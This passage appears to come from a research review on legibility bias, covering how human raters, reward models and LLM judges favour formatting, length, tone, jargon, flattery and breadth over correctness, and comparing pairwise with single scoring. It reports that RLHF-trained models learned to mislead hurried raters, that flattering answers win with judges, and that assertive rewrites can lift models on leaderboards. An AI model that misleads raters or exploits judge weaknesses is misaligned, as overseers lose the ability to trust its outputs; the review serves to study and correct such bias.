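| Arena | Visitors voting on their own prompts | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusal (−31), cautious or noncommittal framing (−21) |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators comparing assistants' replies | Neutral tone without profanity (+14), direct advice instead of questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14), going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
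| Reddit | Forum readers upvoting other people's comments | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10), a definitive answer (+8), informal language (+7) | |

Most of these features are visible at a glance, but people disagree about some of them. Structured formatting and direct, relevant answers tended to win across the datasets, and in one of them, responses that used prose instead of lists did 48 points worse. Jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was popular on Arena, but in PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, it hurt more than any other feature Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. A correction for visible features that works on one group's votes could therefore adjust another group's in the wrong direction.

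None of the features describes whether an answer is correct, but the method could hardly have found one that did. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Embeddings also represent a text's topic and wording much better than its truth. For the back-pain answers, an embedding would probably capture the headings and the mention of an X-ray, but not that 3,200 mg is the wrong limit. The list would therefore have consisted mostly of visible features whether or not voters cared about accuracy.

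The same problem affects how well the features predict votes. Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same data, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On Arena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 30% on HH-RLHF. This suggests that a reward model trained on Arena largely learns a handful of recognisable features. It doesn't follow that visible features decide 93% of votes. If a voter looked up the dose and chose the plain answer, that choice would be noise to a reward model that hadn't learned the dose.

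A feature can also lose votes for good reasons. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. One response suggested outfits, and the other began with the environmental case for renting clothes. The annotators apparently marked such responses down for being irrelevant to the request, as a careful judge would.

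Arena voters' dislike of refusals is not clearly legibility bias either. Movva and colleagues found that voters often preferred a response that fulfilled a sexual or otherwise unsafe request to one that declined it. Someone who asks for erotic fiction and votes for the response that supplies it has probably noticed everything that matters to them.

Votes that accurately record what voters wanted can still make a poor training signal. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 Arena votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss on other skills. A developer who wants a safe assistant may therefore need to correct such votes.

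### Time, tools and expertise

The evidence on whether time, tools or expertise reduce legibility bias is indirect, because none of the following studies had the same people judge a pair of responses both before and after checking them.

Most research on rating time examines what happens when raters have too little of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters with limited time judged the models' answers, and the researchers checked these verdicts against labels known to be correct. Over 150 hours of human work, they found that the trained models had learned to mislead raters, even though the reward signals were ordinary ones and not designed to encourage deception. An assistant rewarded for what hurried raters can see may therefore learn to mislead them. The study didn't compare hurried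 raters with unhurried ones, so it doesn't show how much extra time would have helped.

Access to tools may do little if raters have no reason to use them. Hosking and colleagues told the workers who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In the experiment on tone, they had to check two texts for seven kinds of error in that time.

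Directing raters' attention to errors may help more. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to nearly every kind of error than the other group's scores were. Looking for errors seems to have led workers to give them more weight. But part of the difference could come from a wish to be consistent, since someone who has just marked a text as inaccurate may be reluctant to give it a 5.

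The evidence on expertise is more extensive. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American contract law professors to answer questions that students might bring to office hours. The professors then made 2,918 choices between pairs of anonymous answers, picking the one they would rather give a student. Some pairs included a colleague's answer and one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or NotebookLM, while others compared the two AI systems. The professors preferred the AI answer to their colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning.

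In testing, the experts took about 45 seconds to choose between two answers, each typically about 90 words long. That left little time to do more than read, although a professor may recognise a misstatement of contract law without looking it up.

Salinas and colleagues tried to make the answers look alike. They told the AI systems to avoid bullet points and keep to the length of a typical professor's answer, and they standardised the typography. They then measured seven surface features by counting words and other simple properties, and estimated how much each affected the professors' choices. In the table, a chance of 50% means no effect, and a lead of one standard deviation is a fairly large difference between two answers:

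| Feature | Chance of winning with a lead of one standard deviation | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 65% | Yes |
| Ease of reading | 43% | Yes |
| Questions and prompts for the student | 41% | Yes |
| Confident tone | 51% | No |
| Legal references | 49% | No |
| Nuanced reasoning | 50% | No |
| Structure | 50% | No |

A confident tone, which seems to have misled the online workers, had no detectable effect on the professors. The estimate is fairly precise, since the upper end of its margin of error corresponds to a chance of only 54%. Experts may depend less on tone because they can judge the law directly, but it may also be that these short answers all sounded fairly confident, or that counting words measures tone poorly. The lack of an effect for structure is harder to interpret because the researchers had already removed most of the formatting.

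The AI answers also won more often than the seven features predicted, and the difference was largest where the features gave them the least advantage. These features therefore can't account for the whole preference, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors were responding at least partly to content. But the AI answers may have had smoother prose or a better order of ideas, which simple counts wouldn't measure, and the researchers did not independently check the answers for accuracy. The comparison also favoured the AI because the professors had aimed to write each answer within three minutes and without research. Length is also hard to interpret, because a longer answer may be more complete or only look more thorough.

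When two or more professors saw the same pair, they agreed more often than their general preference for AI answers would predict. Salinas and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared professional standard, but a shared weakness for polished prose would also produce agreement. Professors whose own answers won most often were not noticeably better at recognising their colleagues' strongest answers.

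To see what expertise adds, researchers need laypeople and experts to judge the same answers. Neither this study nor the large set of clinicians' votes provides that comparison. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) includes both groups. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from two OpenAI models to 25 questions in their own field. For each field, ten laypeople then judged the same answers, as did GPT-4.

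Dietitians agreed with one another about 75% of the time but with the LLM judge only 64% of the time. For psychologists, the figures were 72% and 60%. Laypeople agreed with the LLM judge significantly more than the experts did. The experts' explanations suggest why. They objected to outdated advice, a misleading claim about carbohydrates and a diagnosis based on vague symptoms, while the LLM judge often missed such problems and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer.

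The experts also praised visible virtues such as good organisation, a warm tone and advice to see a professional. This fits the idea that knowledge leads raters to give hidden qualities more weight without giving visible ones less. However, agreement with an LLM judge is only a rough guide to legibility bias, and 25 questions per field is a small sample. The disagreement with LLM judges may also be temporary. In Salinas and colleagues' study, the more recent Llama 4 Maverick matched the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did.

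### Votes without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no preference to express, contrary to the assumption behind all of these studies. They describe preferences that people construct on the spot, and also what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give when asked even though they have no opinion. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello", a polite offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

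Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These shares depend on the researchers' reading of each case and cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common either problem is in general. In a second dataset, which gives a better idea of scale, annotators rated the harmfulness of two requests that differed only in wording. Their ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

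An appendix to the paper qualifies the earlier result that dropping inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of verdicts. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with panels drawn from everyone, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Being consistent does not make an annotator right. The annotators were also rating how harmful a request was, not choosing between two responses.

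The two kinds of unsettled preference, non-attitudes and constructed preferences, affect legibility bias differently. Non-attitudes mostly add noise, which makes every real influence look weaker. Suppose 73% of raters with a real preference choose the formatted answer, but 30% of all votes are coin flips. The formatted answer then wins about 66% of the votes (0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50%). Correct facts would lose influence in the same way, so the relative weight of visible and hidden virtues would stay roughly the same. Constructed preferences are more likely to change that balance. If raters build a preference from whatever stands out, headings and a confident tone have an obvious advantage over a correct drug dose.

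The objection also limits where the definition of legibility bias applies, since full checking does not always lead to a stable verdict. Checking should settle a question about the daily limit of ibuprofen, because there is a correct number. For the tone of a greeting, there may be nothing to check and no stable verdict to compare with. If a question has several legitimate standards, such as whether a neutral reply about a celebrity is balanced or evasive, a rater might check everything and still answer differently a week later.

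Repeating some pairs would help separate these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5–8% of items twice, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If a developer also had annotators check the facts before some of the repeats, the other repeats would show how often annotators change their verdicts without checking. Any additional shift towards the more accurate answer in the fact-checked repeats would be a direct estimate of legibility bias.

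## Comparing two responses versus scoring each one alone

Repeat judgments are easy to collect from a language model because it can judge each time with no memory of its earlier verdict. Researchers can have an LLM judge score a response alone, compare the same response with another, and repeat both steps after changing only the tone. If pairwise comparison strengthens legibility bias, the new tone should change more of the comparisons than of the single scores. Two studies report this result. Part of the gap may arise because single scores are coarse, though, and in more recent tests comparison has detected real differences in quality that single scores missed.

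### Changing only the tone

Tripathi and colleagues needed to be sure that two responses were equally good, so they used a kind of quality that a computer could check. They assembled 400 prompts, each with an ordinary question and three formatting rules. For example, one prompt combines a question about how to pay taxes with rules requiring exactly three paragraphs, three particular keywords, and bullet points in one paragraph. A short program can search a response's text to confirm that it follows all the rules.

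OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the responses and then rewrote them in three tones: assertive, prolix (dense sentences and technical vocabulary) and sycophantic (exceptionally polite and agreeable). Its instructions were to change the tone but keep all factual claims, including false ones. The judges had to consider only the formatting rules. In the pairwise test, they saw each pair in both orders and could choose either response or a tie. In single scoring, they rated each response from 1 to 7. A tie was always the correct verdict because the original and the rewrite both followed every rule.

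A second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six models, where no program can determine which answer is better. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three tones, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted a flip whenever the rewritten answer won.

| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring singly | Ties on equal pairs when comparing | Ties on equal pairs when scoring singly |
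|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Size had no consistent effect on the flip rates. The larger Llama model flipped more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model flipped less often than its smaller counterpart. On the equal pairs, the larger judges were most susceptible to assertiveness, while the smaller ones were often swayed by prolixity.

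The tie rates are firmer evidence than the flip rates, because only the first experiment has a correct verdict. On an open question, a more confident or courteous answer may be slightly better, so some flips could be reasonable. Averaged over the four judges, pairwise verdicts flipped in 35.5% of cases for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy, which are surprisingly similar rates for such different tones. Perhaps o3-mini made weak answers clearer whichever tone it used, and the judges responded to that. A neutral rewrite would show how many verdicts flip without any change of tone. Clearer rewriting can't explain the gap between comparison and single scoring, though, since the judges saw the same rewritten answers in both.

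### Steady scores or coarse ones

A more serious objection is that single scores may flip less often only because they tie more often. Suppose a judge's underlying ratings of two answers are 5.4 and 5.9, and an assertive tone adds 0.8 to the weaker one. In a direct comparison, the weaker answer now wins by 6.2 to 5.9. If the judge instead scores each answer alone in whole numbers, the scores change from 5 and 6 to a tie at 6. The bias is the same size in both cases, but only the comparison flips. A bonus smaller than one point can raise a rounded score by at most one, so the lower-scored answer can tie the other but not overtake it.

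Tripathi and colleagues tried to get finer scores by averaging the numbers from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge model gave each one. Two different texts should almost never get exactly the same average. Yet the judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of the equal pairs, so either the researchers rounded the averages or the judges put nearly all their probability on one number. The high tie rate is also easy to achieve, because a judge that gave every response a 7 would tie on all of these pairs and get a perfect result.

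The severity test checks whether single scores distinguish good responses from bad ones. GPT-4 wrote responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules and made them more assertive. The two larger judges had to rank a fully compliant response in its original tone above each of these. Both methods usually identified the compliant response when the other had no added assertiveness, especially if it broke several rules. Added assertiveness made comparison much less accurate when the other response broke one or two rules, while single scoring stayed about as accurate.

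A judge that gave everything a 7 would have failed this test, so ties alone do not explain why single scores are steady. The objection still partly holds for smaller differences. A broken rule is a clear fault and probably large enough to change a score on a seven-point scale, whereas two answers from similar assistants may differ by less than a point. The test also used only one distractor. The formatting rules are fairly easy to check by eye, so the assertive tone mostly drew judges away from another visible quality. The results show that irrelevant features can distract these judges, but they do not show that the judges neglect correct facts.

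In the same paper, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a developer could exploit the effect to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by each method, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked them all again. The bottom three in the pairwise ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, all climbed considerably. The shifts in the single-score ranking were smaller. But that ranking had placed GPT-4 in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, both far less capable models, so it was not much use despite being more stable.

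Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another in a way that single scores can't. On another dataset, Tripathi and colleagues counted how often a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. Some of these contradictions are probably noise. Others could arise because how much a feature counts depends on which two responses are being compared, as psychologists have proposed for people.

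All the judges in these experiments were open models from 2024 or earlier, and two were very small. Tripathi and colleagues left out the GPT models because GPT models had written or edited the test responses, and because they had a strong position bias and did not expose the probabilities that the method required.

### Responses designed to mislead

Jeong and colleagues had already tested OpenAI's models. Their main test set was the adversarial part of LLMBar, which contains 319 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. For example, one instruction asks for a single example of artificial intelligence. The correct response describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the misleading one lists self-driving cars, facial recognition and several medical and financial uses.

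Jeong and colleagues also used 358 ordinary pairs of chat responses from RewardBench. The judges either chose between the two responses or scored each one separately, in which case the response with the higher score won. The separate scores were again probability-weighted averages, which makes exact ties unlikely, so the objection about coarse scores is weaker here.

| Judge | Misleading pairs: comparing | Misleading pairs: scoring singly | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: scoring singly | Break-even share |
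|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 52% | 88% | 76% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 78% | 96% | 92% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 83% | 96% | 89% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-3.5's 36% therefore means that the misleading responses actively attracted it, and its 52% under single scoring is barely better than guessing. Scoring responses separately removed the attraction without enabling GPT-3.5 to recognise the correct response. For GPT-4o the advantage of single scoring was only six pairs out of 319. Unlike the flip rates, then, this gap is much smaller in more capable judges. (For a fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives two different pairwise accuracies, 49% and 61%, and the second equals its accuracy under single scoring.)

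The last column is a calculation from these results. It estimates how common misleading pairs would have to be before single scoring was more accurate overall:

break-even share = loss on ordinary pairs / (loss on ordinary pairs + gain on misleading pairs)

For GPT-4o, scoring each response alone instead of comparing the two loses 3.6 points on ordinary pairs and gains 1.9 on misleading ones. The two methods therefore perform equally well when 3.6 / (3.6 + 1.9), or about 66%, of the pairs are misleading. A developer using GPT-4o to judge ordinary chat should compare responses unless at least about two-thirds of the pairs are as misleading as those in LLMBar. An assistant trained on a judge's verdicts may produce more and more responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses, which could make comparison less reliable over time.

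Some wrong verdicts on LLMBar are not clear evidence of bias, because the label is debatable. One item asks for a witty headline for an article about a study in which spinach raised intelligence. The response labelled as better is "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" Many editors would choose the other response, "Spinach It To Win", which goes on to state that spinach can boost brain power.

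### Flaws that the judge had noticed

Jeong and colleagues also had a judge, apparently GPT-3.5, list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing. They read 100 of the explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

In the signal-extraction account of the bias, a judge discounts hidden quality because its impression of that quality is unreliable. But these judges had written the flaw down, so in those cases the problem seems to have been how much weight they gave it. The finding is suggestive at best, because the judges were told to list weaknesses for both responses, and a judge that lists several mild criticisms may hit on the right one by luck. For "Spinach It To Win", the judge called the headline slightly exaggerated and a bit informal, and it criticized the other headline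 just as mildly. Another limitation is that two members of the research team did the checking themselves.

Simply asking for an explanation before the verdict did not solve the problem. In the main tests it lowered accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 32% for GPT-3.5 and from 86% to 83% for GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues suspected that the judge was already comparing while it explained, so that the attractions of one response coloured its account of the other. Their remedy, PREPAIR, separates the two activities:

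1. The judge reads the instruction and the first response, and writes an assessment of that response alone.
2. In a separate run, it does the same for the second response.
3. It then sees the instruction, both responses and both assessments, and chooses.

In the example about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 picked the long list when it explained its choice in the ordinary way, praising the list's breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it noted that the instruction asked for one example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

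To check that separation was responsible, Jeong and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge wrote an assessment of each response in the same format but with both responses in view. The accuracies on the misleading pairs were:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 36% | 68% | 78% | 86% |
| Assessments written with both in view | 38% | 69% | 78% | 86% |
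| PREPAIR | 54% | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| Single scoring | 52% | 78% | 83% | 88% |

Writing the assessments separately produced nearly all the improvement for the two weaker judges. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from PREPAIR, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o remained slightly more accurate when scoring each response alone.

PREPAIR was meant to keep the advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs, and it mostly did. On MT-Bench, it performed about as well as plain comparison for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and about three points worse for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. It was still more accurate than single scoring for all four. It needs two extra judge runs per pair, although a developer who compares one response with many others can reuse the assessment of that response.

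Directing a judge back to the instruction may also make it harder to mislead, even when it compares the two responses side by side. When GPT-3.5 wrote criteria for the particular instruction before comparing the responses directly, its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 36% to 54%, the same as with PREPAIR. Combining the two methods raised it to 58%.

### Differences that single scores miss

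Evidence from a stronger judge is more favorable to comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a practical task in which a developer generates several responses to a prompt and has a judge pick the best. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, the responses came from several versions of Meta's Llama models, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.

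GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Offering a judge a longer scale, then, does not guarantee finer scores. On 7,000 pairs, the two methods compared as follows:

| Result | Scoring singly | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference label when neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

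The last row measures how much better the judge's choices were than random picks, with 100% meaning it always picked the response with the better reference label. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately unhelpful, and these easy pairs raised both figures.

Scoring each response alone produced ties in 3,662 pairs where the reference label favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. Accuracy ranged from 66% for pairs with similar reference labels to 94% for pairs whose labels were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences in many of the pairs that single scores had tied.

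Landesberg did not add distractors, so the study can't show how much of the 78.5% depended on substance. The reference labels came with the dataset, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality. If the labels are biased toward headings or length, a judge with the same bias would look accurate.

Like the smaller judges, GPT-5 also seems to tend to avoid ties. The published figures imply that about 520 pairs were tied under both single scores and reference labels, and that GPT-5 still chose a winner in at least 60% of them when comparing the responses. We don't know what it based those choices on, but a distractor would have the most influence on pairs like these.

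These findings are compatible with Tripathi and colleagues'. Comparing two responses seems to be more sensitive to any difference between them than scoring each one alone. Judges who compare responses often pick the better one if there is one, but they choose by tone if the responses differ only in tone.

How much this matters depends on what the verdict is for. A user who needs one good answer loses nothing when tone settles a real tie, but a reward model learns from every verdict. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 training pairs are real ties and that the more assertive answer wins 80% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% chance of winning corresponds to a gap in strength of about 1.4, so a reward model that fits those pairs will give assertiveness a bonus of 1.4 points. If tone works the same way in the other 600 pairs, an assertive answer can outscore one that is better by a full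 point. Discarding every pair whose answers get equal scores when scored alone would remove this source of bias, but it would also remove 60% of Landesberg's pairs, most of them informative.

Scoring each response several times and averaging the results is a less wasteful way to get finer scores. In a pilot with 500 prompts and four responses to each, Landesberg averaged five scores per response. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but the judge's accuracy at picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

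Single scoring sometimes does better than comparison even without distractors. In a small test, the judge compared every pair among four responses. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% of the possible improvement by comparing and 26% by single scoring. GPT-5 achieved 69% by comparing and 80% by single scoring, but on only 40 prompts. A larger but very incomplete set of GPT-5's comparisons among four responses gave the opposite result, 51% for comparison and 21% for single scoring. Comparison's large advantage on the 7,000 pairs may therefore depend on having only two candidates, or on which prompts and responses the judge sees.

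### When quality is hard to see

In all of these tests, a careful reader could usually work out which response was better. Comparison may help less when the judge cannot see the relevant quality at all, as with the ibuprofen dose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on this from proposals for AI safety research. Experts also find the merit of a research plan hard to judge, but these proposals are not assistant responses, so the results bear only indirectly on assistants.

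Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions about research problems. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of these pairs.

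The best model the researchers tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time when it compared proposals and 58% when it scored each one alone. With less computation for reasoning, the figures were 48% and 46%. Each gap amounts to about two of the 92 pairs, too few to show that either method was better. Coarse scores are unlikely to explain this, because the model scored single proposals to two decimal places. The result fits the idea that comparison helps judges scale a quality mainly when they can see it, but a test this small could easily miss a modest advantage.

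Some of the errors do resemble legibility bias. The researchers and the models had the same instructions, which were to assess a proposal's merit as research and not to focus on how well it answered the question that had prompted it. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three pairs.

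Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same settings, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. It may have favored proposals that answered the question, an obvious feature, over the ones the researchers chose. In most conversations with an assistant, the user does want the question answered, so a judge that had learned to reward this would usually be right.

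The other models Baig and colleagues tested did little or no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near 50%, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, so a score somewhat below 50% may be due to chance. A score reliably below 50% would mean the model favored something in the proposals that the researchers counted against them.

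## Formatting, length, jargon and breadth

Besides tone, a judge can see at a glance whether an answer uses lists, how long it is and how many topics it covers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how these features, along with jargon and flattery, affect the choices of reward models, LLM judges and people. The reward models and people largely agreed about lists, but the reward models were much more likely than people were to choose answers that use jargon or that mention many topics without explaining any of them.

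### Rewriting an answer twice

Measuring the effect of jargon requires two answers that differ only in their jargon. A language model can add jargon to an existing answer, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. A reward model scored one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which could be misread as evidence that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

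The solution is to rewrite the review a second time, restoring the initial vowel, and compare the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling and score −5.6, so the vowel makes no difference. The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that they affect the score independently of the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each feature by having GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. The questions for lists, length and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the breadth questions were about research on language processing.

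Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then judged the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. Let *m* be 1 if the model prefers the answer with the added feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

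The skew rate is how often the model chooses the altered answer, and the miscalibration rate is how often it disagrees with people. Neither rate compares the model with a judge who has checked everything. If people and models both favor lists too much, the miscalibration rate will be low.

Reward models learn from pairwise labels but score one response at a time. Their scores can therefore show whether an answer with a visible feature scores higher than an otherwise equal one, but not whether comparing answers makes the effect stronger. The LLM judges did compare the answers, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not have them score the same answers individually.

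### Where models and people disagree

| Added feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Breadth without detail | About 61% | Much less often |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs with lists, compared with more than 50% for jargon and for breadth. To interpret these rates, it helps to know how often two judges would disagree if their choices were unrelated. If the model chooses the altered answer with probability *s* and people with probability *p*, the expected rate is

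s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

For lists this is about 19%, so most of the agreement arises because people and the reward models both usually chose the list. For jargon it is about 49%, so the reward models did no better than chance at picking out the pairs in which people liked the jargon, even though they chose it less than half the time.

The result for lists may be flawed, because the paper's appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. If GPT-4o received that instruction, it may have left the lists in both versions. A copying error in the appendix seems more likely, because both people and models strongly preferred one version, which would be hard to explain if both versions contained lists.

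Other studies find that people's taste for formatting varies. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in the Community Alignment dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, although lists are strongly preferred overall. No other preference they measured varied as much between annotators. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), bold and italic text was clearly associated with winning in one dataset, less so in Arena votes and hardly at all in PRISM. LLM judges may vary less. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of the five strongly favoured formatted versions of identical text, while two human annotators chose the formatted versions 57% of the time.

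The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, while the LLM judges chose them 75–85% of the time. GPT-4o had been instructed to agree with the user and mirror their language without going "over the top", so the judges were not responding only to crude praise.

People also seem to reward flattery in ordinary use, but only slightly. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 49,383 votes by members of the public who had talked to two anonymous models. A lead of one standard deviation in flattery multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. Adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced this to 1.12, or a 53% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The same lead in achieving the user's goal gave about 56%. But an LLM scored both qualities, and if it mistook polish for substance, the estimate for substance would include some of the effect of polish.

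### Breadth without depth

The preference for breadth fits the legibility hypothesis most closely. Anyone can see that an answer covers eight topics, but noticing that it explains none of them takes careful reading and often some knowledge of the subject. If a broad answer to the back-pain question mentioned medication, posture, exercise, sleep, stress and medical advice without giving a dose, it would look more thorough than the plain answer but be less useful.

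Checking the facts would not necessarily expose this weakness. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may penalise them less. Someone with the dose tables open could find an error in the answer that gives 3,200 mg, but none in the answer with only a suggestion to consider suitable medication. To mark the second answer down, they would have to notice what is missing. Giving raters time to check claims could therefore even favour vague answers, unless they also ask whether the answer contains enough information to act on.

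In the experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to write a broad version that touched on many aspects without giving enough detail about any of them, and a specific version that explained the most relevant aspect in more depth at roughly the same length. Length is therefore unlikely to account for the preference. In one pair, the specific answer discusses particular kinds of language model and how researchers adapt them, while the broad answer has headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". The human majority chose the specific answer, but the reward model scored the broad one higher.

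That pair also shows a problem with the experiment, because the broad answer is formatted as a list. If adding breadth usually added headings, and removing breadth removed them, the second rewrite would not cancel this side effect. Some of the 61% could then reflect the familiar preference for lists. Repeating the test with both answers in plain paragraphs would separate the effect of breadth from that of formatting.

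The human verdicts on breadth are also weaker evidence than those on the other features. The questions required specialist knowledge, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged these pairs themselves, knowing what the study was about. They agreed with one another more than the online workers did on any other feature.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that models judging answers about images tend to prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge can therefore do well on an ordinary test by favoring the more informative answer, as long as that answer is usually correct.

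### How reward models learn these preferences

All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same preferences in 2,500 of its pairs. Annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe such features as shortcuts, which help a reward model predict its training labels but mislead it when they no longer correlate with quality.

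Jargon may be an example. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in answers that show knowledge of the subject, which could explain why answers with jargon win slightly more than half the time. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon added no knowledge, and people rejected it about four times out of five. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

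On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had a weak negative correlation with winning for people (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive one for the reward models (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data.

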